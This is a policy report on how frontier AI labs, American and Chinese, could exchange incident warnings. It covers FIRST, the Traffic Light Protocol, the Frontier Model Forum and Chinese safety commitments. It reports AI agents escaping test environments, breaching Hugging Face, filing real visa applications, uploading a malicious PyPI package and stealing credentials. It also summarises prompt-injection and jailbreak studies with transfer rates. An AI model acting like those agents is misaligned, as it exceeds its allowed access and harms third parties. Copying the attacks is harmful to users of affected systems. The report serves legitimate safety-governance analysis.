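# Chinese frontier AI developers and cross-border incident warning among AI labs

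## What is an incident warning community, and which ones do AI developers have now?

An incident warning community is a group of organisations that agree to alert one another, quickly and in confidence, when something has gone wrong or when one of them finds a flaw that the others probably share. Computer security teams have run such communities since around 1990. Frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability, began building one in 2023 and signed an agreement to exchange warnings in March 2025. All the signatories are American. Several frontier developers are Chinese, and whether they could join such a community depends a good deal on its purpose. People use the same terms for arrangements that work quite differently.

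AI incidents are events in which an AI system causes serious harm or comes close to it, through misuse, an attack, a malfunction or its own unintended actions. Many occurred in 2026. GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, opens with AI agents that broke out of testing environments and got into other companies' systems, and agents that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models and code. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a milder case. An Anthropic model under test could not load the practice copy of a US government form, so it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of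 which the department processed. No one was harmed, but any other lab testing agents on mock-up forms would have wanted to know about it well before Anthropic told the public in October.

### Warnings, reports, responses and government lines

The Frontier Model Forum is the industry body through which leading US developers share information about threats and flaws. In May 2026 it published a short issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, that tried to clarify the three terms in its title. The Forum argues that people treat them as one thing and then design channels that are too broad for anyone to act on, or too narrow to give a regulator real oversight.

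The Forum uses "information sharing" to mean warnings among peers. Labs both send and receive these warnings. The sharing is voluntary and continuous, and no law or defined event has to trigger it. For example, a lab that finds a prompt that gets its model to ignore its safeguards tells other labs, because the same prompt probably works on their models, and it expects them to do the same next time.

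Legally required incident reports go one way, from company to authority, within a set time after an event that crosses some threshold. Californian officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the authorities in the European Union, but GovAI points out that the EU regime does not require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. A company can therefore meet all its reporting obligations without informing any other lab. The United States has since been expanding mandatory reporting. According to Hoefer, after Anthropic's disclosure in October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process.

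Joint response means containing and recovering from an ongoing incident. The affected developer's own engineers, lawyers and security staff do most of this. The Frontier Model Forum lists external counsel, forensic consultants, security contractors, government agencies and sector bodies as outsiders who might help. The list does not include rival developers, which seems realistic because a company in the middle of a breach will let a contractor into its systems much sooner than a competitor.

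The Forum's scheme does not cover communication lines between governments, such as the one for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026. Such a line connects officials, so a company's information can be shared through it only if the company tells its own government and that government decides to pass it on.

These distinctions matter because information shared through one channel can end up in another. The Forum argues that a company will rationally share less if taking part in a sharing forum exposes it to reporting duties. The Forum presumably had in mind American and European regulators and companies' fear of penalties or lawsuits, but the argument applies equally to the reporting duties of whoever receives a warning. If the law in the recipient's country requires it to pass on what it learns, a confidential message to a peer becomes a report to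 a foreign state that the sender never agreed to make. Much of the disagreement about Chinese membership is about this possibility.

The Forum and GovAI disagree about whether the law should require developers to report near misses. The Forum would leave them mostly to voluntary channels, because it thinks broad legal triggers flood regulators with unimportant reports and discourage candour. GovAI wants the law to cover them, noting that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. The evidence from 2026 favours GovAI on how incidents come to light, because voluntary disclosure was patchy and sometimes late. Neither proposal would do much to make warnings reach other developers faster. A mandatory report helps them only if someone passes on its contents, which GovAI addresses in a separate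 recommendation.

### How security responders come to trust one another

The obvious model is FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, the global association of cybersecurity response teams. FIRST (2018) counted 387 teams in 83 countries. *FIRST Membership*, a page from Monash University's member team, now puts the total at more than 695 members in 105 countries. It is difficult to trust so many organisations with news of an unpatched flaw, and FIRST has designed its admission procedure around that problem.

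A team that wants to join FIRST must begin by finding two existing members to sponsor it, and the main sponsor should come from outside the team's parent organisation. The full process has fifteen steps and takes roughly seven months (FIRST, 2023). The team scores itself against a standard maturity model and must reach a minimum on eleven points, including its mandate, authority and code of conduct. The main sponsor visits in person or by video and writes a report, and both sponsors write letters of support. The secretariat and a membership committee check the file, then send it to the member teams, who can raise objections before the board votes. A rejected team may reapply once it can explain convincingly what has changed.

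Sponsorship works because a member that vouches for a careless team damages its own reputation, and its next letter counts for less. According to FIRST's guide to site visits (2020), the primary reason for a visit is to protect the confidentiality of information that members share. The visitor asks how the team classifies information, who in the parent company can see it, how the team destroys old records, and where it would store FIRST's data in its incident-tracking system. FIRST acknowledges that a visit does not make a team trusted: "Trust may develop with time and through interaction with other teams." Trusted Introducer, a European counterpart, also requires two sponsors and a community vote, but its process takes four to five weeks.

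Once a team joins the community, the Traffic Light Protocol governs what it may do with a warning. The sender attaches a colour label to each message to show how widely the receiver may share it. The current version, FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* 2.0, has four labels. The 2022 revision also added a stricter variant of amber for information that must stay inside the receiving organisation, according to the user guide from CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency. The last column of the table is an inference from the labels' definitions about what happens to each label when the receiver's government has a legal right to the message's contents.

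| Label | Who may see the message | If the receiver must tell its government |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it | The sender's condition fails at once |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the receiver's organisation who need to know | The condition fails |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know | The condition fails, unless the authority is itself such a client |
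| TLP:GREEN | The wider community, though not through public channels | Often little changes, since government teams may belong to the community |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Nothing changes |

Members follow the labels more out of habit than compulsion. Candidates must describe how they support and use the protocol, but FIRST only "strongly recommends" the protocol and its code of ethics, and neither is mandatory. Reciprocity keeps members honest day to day. A team applying to FIRST must say what it plans to contribute as well as why it wants to join, and a member that only collects warnings gives the others less and less reason to send any.

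The sanction behind all of this is exclusion, which for leaks is probably informal in most cases. Members have no duty to send anything, so they can leave a team that forwards a red message off the next distribution list while it formally remains a member. Formal exclusion can also happen without misconduct. FIRST suspended Huawei in 2019 because of US export controls.

These arrangements depend less than one might expect on members being able to keep secrets from their own governments. Government and national teams are ordinary members of FIRST, so anyone who writes to the full list knows that the message will reach state bodies in many countries. Sponsorship still works without such secrecy, since a sponsor can vouch for a team's competence and good faith whatever the law in the team's country. Reciprocity requires that members be free to send findings abroad, although a lack of secrecy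 harms it indirectly once other members start holding back.

A company that is legally required to hand over what it learns cannot honestly promise to respect narrow sharing labels such as TLP:RED, however scrupulous its staff. Vetting may miss this problem, because a visitor can find the locks, access logs and written policies in order without ever considering the law. FIRST's application form asks whether any legal considerations affect the handling of information, but the question is optional. The threat of exclusion can deter carelessness and bad faith, but it loses most of its force against a company that is obeying its own country's law.

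This is a matter of degree, because every government can compel some disclosure. The White House now asks American labs for immediate notice of incidents. But what triggers the duty to report matters a great deal. A company's peers can usually accept a duty to report harm that has already occurred. If the company must report a flaw as soon as it learns of it, before anyone has a fix, its government gains information it could use against everyone else with the same flaw. China's 2021 vulnerability rules make this a practical question for any community considering a Chinese member.

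### The circle that exists

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It is a small non-profit funded by its members' fees. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) shows operating revenue of $3 million for the 2025 financial year and a board with one representative from each of the six companies.

The Frontier Model Forum began modestly, by alerting the right researchers at other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) and when OpenAI published reports on how attackers were using its products. Meanwhile, company lawyers and technical staff spent about a year agreeing on what the firms could safely tell one another. The Forum announced the resulting agreement on 28 March 2025 in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. All the members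 signed it. Sharing is voluntary, and at that stage only members could take part.

The agreement covers three kinds of information. The first is flaws in models, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning, where somebody plants corrupted material in a model's training data. The second is threats: who is trying to break into or manipulate frontier models, how they do it, and what traces they leave. The third is what the Frontier Model Forum calls capabilities of concern, abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as building biological or chemical weapons, offensive hacking, or acting autonomously. The agreement also restricts how recipients may use the information. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, including repairing one's own systems, designing safety tests and training a model to close a known gap. All nine are limited to safety and security, so a company may not use a rival's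 findings to make its own product more capable.

These categories fit attacks better than accidents. If a model files real visa applications because a practice page would not load, there is no jailbreak or intruder. The nearest category is "model autonomy", under capabilities of concern, but it fits loosely because the ability to fill in a web form is hardly alarming in itself. Another lab would want to know how the model got out of the test environment. The companies can share such information, but the agreement does not obviously call for it. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), in slides for a workshop at the US standards institute NIST, also described itself as "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

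In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information in all three of the agreement's categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to produce guidance and test datasets for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful ends. By May, the Forum was crediting the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

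This is the Forum's account of its own work. It contains no count of warnings, no typical delay between discovery and alert, and no example of an attack that failed because one company had warned another. Confidentiality explains part of that, but an outsider still cannot tell whether members alert each other within hours or compile collections of attacks over months. The mention of jailbreak collections hints at the second. The Forum seems to have built the legal and technical infrastructure for a warning community and shown that members will use it, but it has not shown that warnings reach them quickly.

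No Chinese developer is a member. The Forum's most recent dated list, in the brief of 12 May 2026, has the same six names: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The published rules do not mention nationality. A candidate must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, so a developer several months behind the leaders can meet the definition. The Forum's *Membership* sets stricter conditions on conduct. A member must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety, publish its guidelines for evaluating them, show that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release, and commit to three years of financial support.

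So the written criteria would not exclude a qualified Chinese company. The present members might still refuse to admit one, particularly because the Forum also works against distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one), which US companies accuse Chinese developers of doing. The Forum has said twice this year that it wants to extend sharing to non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies", but it has not said which ones.

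No European company belongs to the Forum either. Mistral, the French company that is Europe's best-known model developer, is not on the Forum's list, although it signed the Seoul commitments, the voluntary safety promises that AI companies began making in May 2024. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but takes part as part of Google. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI is also absent. All six members are American companies, so the usual label "Western" is too broad. Mistral has European authorities to report to, but their regime does not routinely pass lessons from one developer to another, and Mistral is not included when the American labs share theirs. If the Forum does open up, Mistral would be a much easier first case than any Chinese company, and how the members handled it would show how widely they intend to open the Forum.

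### The contacts of September 2026

Three of the six have since begun working more closely together. On 15 September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, told reporters in Washington that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of the briefing, adds that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver. Competitors who coordinate can break competition law, and fear of doing so has long been one reason labs share little with one another. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff are less confident than OpenAI and have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to exfiltrate data. The bill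 treats Chinese developers as a subject of warnings, which makes it an awkward starting point for including them as recipients.

The contacts soon became more formal, and by late September the three companies were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI that would operate without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays reports that the body would write rules for how developers test models before release, how they report safety incidents, and how outside auditors earn certification. The companies modeled it on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Such an authority could help a warning community by deciding what counts as an incident and how a company should write one up, but setting standards is a different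 job from sending urgent alerts at any hour.

Its membership was still open in September. In a Chinese account of the plan, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 reported that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that the authority would become a barrier to entry and leave open-model developers without a say in the rules. These concerns apply directly to most leading Chinese developers, because they publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

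Chinese and Western companies do belong to some of the same AI bodies. In August 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which promotes open infrastructure for AI agents, announced 57 new members, with Alibaba, Visa and Wells Fargo among its Gold Members. Members of such a foundation work on technology they intend to publish, so they don't have to trust Alibaba with secrets.

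## Which Chinese developers could join, and what have they promised?

Joining a warning community would require much more of a Chinese company than joining an open-source foundation does. Its models would have to be similar enough to American ones that a flaw in one would matter to the makers of the other. It would need staff who could check a warning and act on it within hours, and current members would want some evidence that it keeps its promises. Around nine Chinese companies build models that might qualify. Only Zhipu has publicly shown much ability to respond, and it still hasn't delivered on its main promise from 2024.

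### Who is close enough to the frontier

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed safety disclosures by nine companies it picked as China's leading developers: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai abroad. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises the review. *Red Lines* (2026), an American assessment of the security risks from Chinese AI, counts at least seven developers with formidable systems, which they release with open weights.

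Estimates of how far behind Chinese developers are vary. In June 2026 Zhipu's GLM-5.2 impressed Silicon Valley by matching models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which had come out in February. Even by CAISI's less favourable comparison, Zhipu was about four months behind, which should be close enough to pass the Frontier Model Forum's test for a frontier model.

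Moonshot probably passes too. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October (Willison, 2026). DeepSeek's position has been less stable. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies twice a year in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), nearly dropped DeepSeek in April because it had no model in the top ten of a public leaderboard. The institute kept DeepSeek in for one more edition, and DeepSeek then released its V4 model. A community that admitted members strictly by capability would have to keep revising its list.

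### What the Seoul signatories promised

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit there on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, which include all six current members of the Frontier Model Forum, Mistral, and firms from Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory. Four more companies had joined by 7 February 2025, when the UK government last updated its official page, including two from China, MiniMax and 01.AI.

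Only two of the nine leading Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, have signed. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun and Tencent have not. 01.AI also signed, but SemiAnalysis did not count it among the leaders.

The signatories' main promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. In this framework, each company would say which risks from its models it would consider intolerable, how it will tell when a model is getting close to them, and what it will do then. Signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

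The commitments devote much less space to warnings. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists "to work toward information sharing" among its good practices, but the clause specifies no recipients, kinds of information or deadline. Another listed practice is to encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities, and a lab could follow both without contacting a competitor.

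A later paragraph of the Seoul text is more awkward for a cross-border community because it says companies should still share details too sensitive to publish with trusted actors, "including their respective home governments". The text defines a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. Zhipu would therefore be acting in the spirit of the text if it gave Beijing a confidential account of a dangerous capability. The text was written to get companies talking to their regulators, and it does not seem to address cases where the sensitive details came from a foreign competitor.

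None of the Chinese signatories appears to have kept the main promise. In October 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments. In June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework from Zhipu.

The lack of a published framework is a fair criticism of these developers, but a weaker one than it might seem. Mistral had not published one by June 2026 either. At least 12 companies worldwide had one by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), but frameworks have proved a weaker guarantee than people hoped. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger line. A missing framework means that a company has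 missed a deadline and that the Forum's members can't compare its thresholds with their own, but it is weak evidence about whether the company would respond to a warning.

Conditions in China do not seem to make such a document impossible. AI Frontiers notes that Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, worked with Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, on a risk strategy and published test results alongside it.

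### Why most stayed out, and what they signed at home

The most detailed account of the Chinese absence is Singer's (2025) article for the Carnegie Endowment, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. Singer writes that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit and that the poor turnout did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest. He does not give any company's reason for declining.

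He says China often launches its own version of an international initiative before or instead of joining it, because an idea with Chinese roots is easier to defend politically. For example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration in 2023. The same may have happened with company promises. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, signed a set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, and sixteen of them had not signed at Seoul.

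China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance led the effort, and CAICT, a think tank, announced the result. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides the alliance and houses the think tank. Singer thinks the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese commitments directly, because the two are similar and share some identical phrases. The table compares his account of the Chinese commitments with the Seoul text on the points that matter for warnings. Red-teaming means attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses.

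| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Chinese commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats; risk assessment before release and, where appropriate, during training | Red-teaming to identify severe threats |
| Dangerous results | Thresholds set in advance; no development or release if safeguards cannot keep risk below them | Much less emphasis on red lines |
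| Disclosure | Public reports on abilities, limits and suitable uses; fuller detail for home governments and other trusted actors | Openness with the public and government about abilities, limits and risks |
| Flaws and incidents | A promise to work toward sharing information; encouragement for outsiders who report vulnerabilities | More detailed security requirements for data and critical infrastructure |
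| Open models | No separate clause | A specific line on safety measures for open-source projects |

The two texts are similar enough on testing and disclosure that a company could follow both with the same staff and procedures. Their difference over thresholds matters more. If a community wants members to report a "capability of concern" (the term in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement), each member needs some idea in advance of which capabilities would concern it. Signatories of the Chinese text have not promised to decide this. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show it was embracing AI, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies had hurt the economy.

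Neither text requires anyone to warn another developer. The Seoul clause on information sharing comes closest, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have not accepted it.

The Chinese commitments carry one kind of weight that the Seoul ones lack, because a company that signs them is probably acting with official approval and may be getting an early look at future law. Singer points out that the same alliance's recommendations and pledges from 2019 and 2020 laid the groundwork for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company would likewise want official approval before joining a warning community abroad, so an American lab would be dealing with a firm whose participation the ministry could end.

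In July 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association reissued the domestic commitments with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and frontier risks, AI Frontiers reports. DeepSeek, however, was missing from this second round. The association had started that February as China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

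### Could they act on a warning?

Having staff on duty who can reproduce a reported flaw and change a model matters more here than promises. Outsiders know very little about whether companies have such staff, and most of what they know comes from the AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the domains within their expertise against fixed standards, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the results.

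The table gives the three Chinese companies' grades, with three others for comparison. Meta is the lowest-graded Frontier Model Forum member in the index, which does not cover Amazon or Microsoft.

| Company | Overall (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Zhipu | D- (0.88) | F | D- | D |
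| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

Zhipu and Alibaba are closer to Meta on information sharing than on anything else in the table, and all three Chinese companies scored higher overall than Mistral. But the index relies mainly on public documents, so it is hard to tell a company with poor safety from one that says little about it. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the survey. The experts also thought the Chinese grades largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative. They called waiting for government guidance on the most extreme risks "complete passivity".

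One indicator covers companies' commitments to tell governments, other developers and the public about serious incidents, and their record of doing so. For the Forum's members, the evidence includes their 2025 sharing agreement. For DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, the 2026 edition only summarises Chinese rules that require providers to deal with unlawful content and report it to the authorities. Those rules apply to every provider, so they don't show how a particular company would handle a message from a foreign lab. OpenAI's entry isn't reassuring either, since the company told the institute that no written policy requires it to notify any outside body.

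Zhipu has disclosed more. In its survey answers for the previous edition, which the Future of Life Institute published in December 2025, the company said it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this within the past year. It said it could also quickly tighten safeguards or switch off particular functions, such as web browsing. It reported that it had held at least one full live emergency drill and had written a response plan with a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. It also reported having 24-hour contacts at the relevant government agencies for particular kinds of risk, but mentioned no equivalent contact at another developer.

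That is roughly what a sponsor would hope to find when visiting a team that is applying to FIRST. But these are Zhipu's own claims, and the institute says it cannot independently verify what companies tell it.

Zhipu showed some of this publicly in August 2026. Its new model, GLM-5.3, was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, so the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access first. Zhipu had deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks, but wrote in the model card for *GLM-5.3* that the capability "developed faster than we expected". The Forum's members agreed to share this sort of finding with one another, and Zhipu disclosed it publicly before releasing the weights.

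Zhipu also seems to have learned quickly to report cybersecurity findings. CAISI noted that Zhipu had reported no cyber test results of its own for GLM-5.2 in June. Two months later, Zhipu published GLM-5.3's scores on two hacking benchmarks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It also opened a Security Disclosure Ledger listing 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. A list of that size suggests that Zhipu has some system for recording and tracking flaws in other people's software, but it doesn't show how promptly Zhipu tells the maintainers or how useful they find the reports.

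After a short delay, Zhipu released the weights under a permissive licence, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before they can use the models most capable of hacking. Zhipu's 12-hour rollback works on the service it runs itself but cannot recall downloaded copies, and NIST, CAISI's parent body, points out that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can get around the model's safeguards. A warning would therefore be much less useful if it reached Zhipu even a day after a release instead of before it.

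Still, Zhipu meets more of the Frontier Model Forum's conditions than its D- suggests. It has shown that a safety review can delay a release. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, was the only leader of a company in the index to sign the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely. His signature should satisfy the requirement to acknowledge publicly that frontier models are dangerous. But Zhipu has not published guidelines for evaluating its models, which the Forum also requires. Zhipu is the Chinese company best prepared to join, but it is also among the hardest to admit because it is on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled items without a licence.

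There is much less evidence on the other companies. Alibaba divides safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and a separate company-wide security team, and the index's reviewers thought it more open than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. ByteDance has reportedly set up a top-level department for AI data and safety under Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive. But TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) lists duties that are mostly about sourcing, cleaning and checking training data, and nothing in the description suggests that the department would handle urgent reports from outside the company.

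Published safety test results are scarce across the industry. SemiAnalysis found safety results for 31 (3.6%) of the 857 models that the nine leading developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only nine had results available at or before launch. The 3.6% figure probably makes flagship models look worse than they are, because the total goes back to years when hardly anyone published such tests and presumably includes many minor variants. Even so, nine is very few for more than five years of releases. The companies may also test in private, but another lab deciding whether to send a warning can't rely on tests it has never seen.

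Outside organizations are filling some of the gap. CAICT, the think tank behind the 2024 commitments, now runs rounds of safety assessments that Chinese firms can register for, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Concordia AI tests Chinese and Western models on a public monitoring platform. Its first-quarter report for 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, after an update, the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

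In October, Wagner and Lindblad wrote in Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, about Moonshot's curbs on offensive cyber use of its Kimi models and DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing the task. DeepSeek's work is relevant to the incidents of 2026, several of which involved agents getting round an obstacle in a test. It suggests that DeepSeek has researchers who would understand a warning about such behaviour, even if nobody outside knows whom to send it to.

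Research capacity in China is also growing. Concordia counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, but the research groups are concentrated in universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). University researchers can't patch Qwen or delay a Kimi release. The specialists who already meet with American labs often work outside the developers too. In October, for example, a Concordia delegation visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters to brief its staff, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*.

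## What could warnings between Chinese and Western developers prevent?

Chinese and American developers have reason to warn each other only if the same thing can go wrong for both and the one being warned can still do something about it. Some kinds of incident meet these conditions better than others. The times in the table are rough estimates, based mostly on how quickly the 2026 incidents unfolded.

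| What has gone wrong | Who needs to know | How fast | What a Chinese developer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack works on many vendors' models | Developers of similar models, and companies that run open-weight ones | Days | Filter it out on its own service and retrain; downloaded copies stay exposed |
| Someone has poisoned a dataset or planted malicious code in a software component | Whoever hosts or makes it, then everyone who uses it | Minutes to hours for live code, longer for training data | Stop using it, as any other user could |
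| A criminal group loses its accounts with one provider and moves to another | Abuse teams at the other providers | Hours to days | Close accounts on its own service; nothing if the group runs downloaded weights |
| An agent gets into other people's systems | The victim, then labs that run similar tests | Hours for the victim, days for the labs | Stop its own tests and search its old logs |
| Testing reveals a dangerous capability | Developers about to reach the same level, and governments | Before their next release | Delay the release or add safeguards |

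### Attacks that work on more than one model

The best evidence of a shared weakness comes from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, including DeepSeek V3.1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and gave its user no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

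The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on 15 models. The 44 attacks in this set that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on Qwen never succeeded on Opus 4.5 and succeeded only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% of the time on weaker models. In one family of 63 nearly identical attacks, the agent was told it was inside a simulation with a control panel. These attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

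These figures may overstate how well attacks transfer, because contestants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next. Forty-four attacks is also a small sample. But the gap between the two directions is too large for these problems to explain fully. Anthropic would learn little about its best model from a list of attacks on Qwen, but Alibaba would learn a great deal from a list of attacks on Opus. The Opus list is also more dangerous to share, because its attacks work against nearly every developer's models.

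The evidence on machine-made attacks is more mixed. *JailBound* (2026) describes jailbreaks tuned on a small Qwen model and then tried unchanged on other models, with success rates of 20.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% on GPT-4.1 and 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak methods, the method that transferred best had an average success rate of about 43% across models. But *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that images built to break an even smaller Qwen model had almost no effect on the leading American models. GPT-5 complied with 26% of harmful requests under attack and 24% without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied less often with the image (20%) than without it (30%). The *JailBound* figures may also overstate the effect of the attack, since a model that already complies with a fifth or a quarter of a test's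 harmful requests will appear vulnerable to almost any attack.

Developers share enough weaknesses for some warnings to be useful, and the competition shows who gets them now. Dziemian and colleagues gave each partner lab the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones, and gave the full dataset to the British and American government institutes. The paper names OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta as partners, so these companies can study how people broke Kimi and DeepSeek. It mentions no similar arrangement for Moonshot and DeepSeek, the Chinese companies that developed those models. The public got 95 attacks on Qwen, none of which had worked against any closed model.

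Without these warnings, some American users are worse off, because American companies build on Chinese models. Airbnb's customer-service agent relies partly on Qwen, and the company behind the coding tool Cursor built one of its own models on Kimi. If a US lab finds an attack that works on Kimi and Moonshot isn't told, the next version of Kimi will probably have the same vulnerability, and so may any American product built on it. Telling Moonshot wouldn't fix the copies already downloaded. Each company running one would also need the warning, so that it could add its own filter or move to a newer version, and Moonshot may not know who all of those companies are.

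### Poisoned data and compromised components

AI labs use much of the same ordinary software, so a flaw in it affects them regardless of how their models differ. The clearest example from 2026 is Artifactory, JFrog's server for storing software packages and delivering them to other machines. OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws in it that summer. OpenAI reported them to JFrog, which fixed them, and Willison noted that the release notes for the new version list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

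A Chinese lab running Artifactory could get that fix like any other customer, without joining a warning community. But it could not get notice in the days before the fix existed, when it might have taken the server offline. An unpatched flaw is also the information a sender would least want a foreign government to have. For components like this, it seems right to rely on the vendor, and a warning community would get word out only a little faster.

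Even quick warnings between developers would sometimes come too late. During one of Anthropic's own tests, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, while reasoning that the registry was part of a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model then stole that company's credentials. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package long before any lab knew about it.

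Poisoned training data would give labs more time to respond and might be a stronger case for direct warnings. Developers in both countries train on public web pages and datasets, and someone who corrupted one of these could affect many models with no visible sign for months. A lab that found the corrupted files could name them without revealing anything about its own model. Any lab that received the warning could check the claim and drop the files from its next training run.

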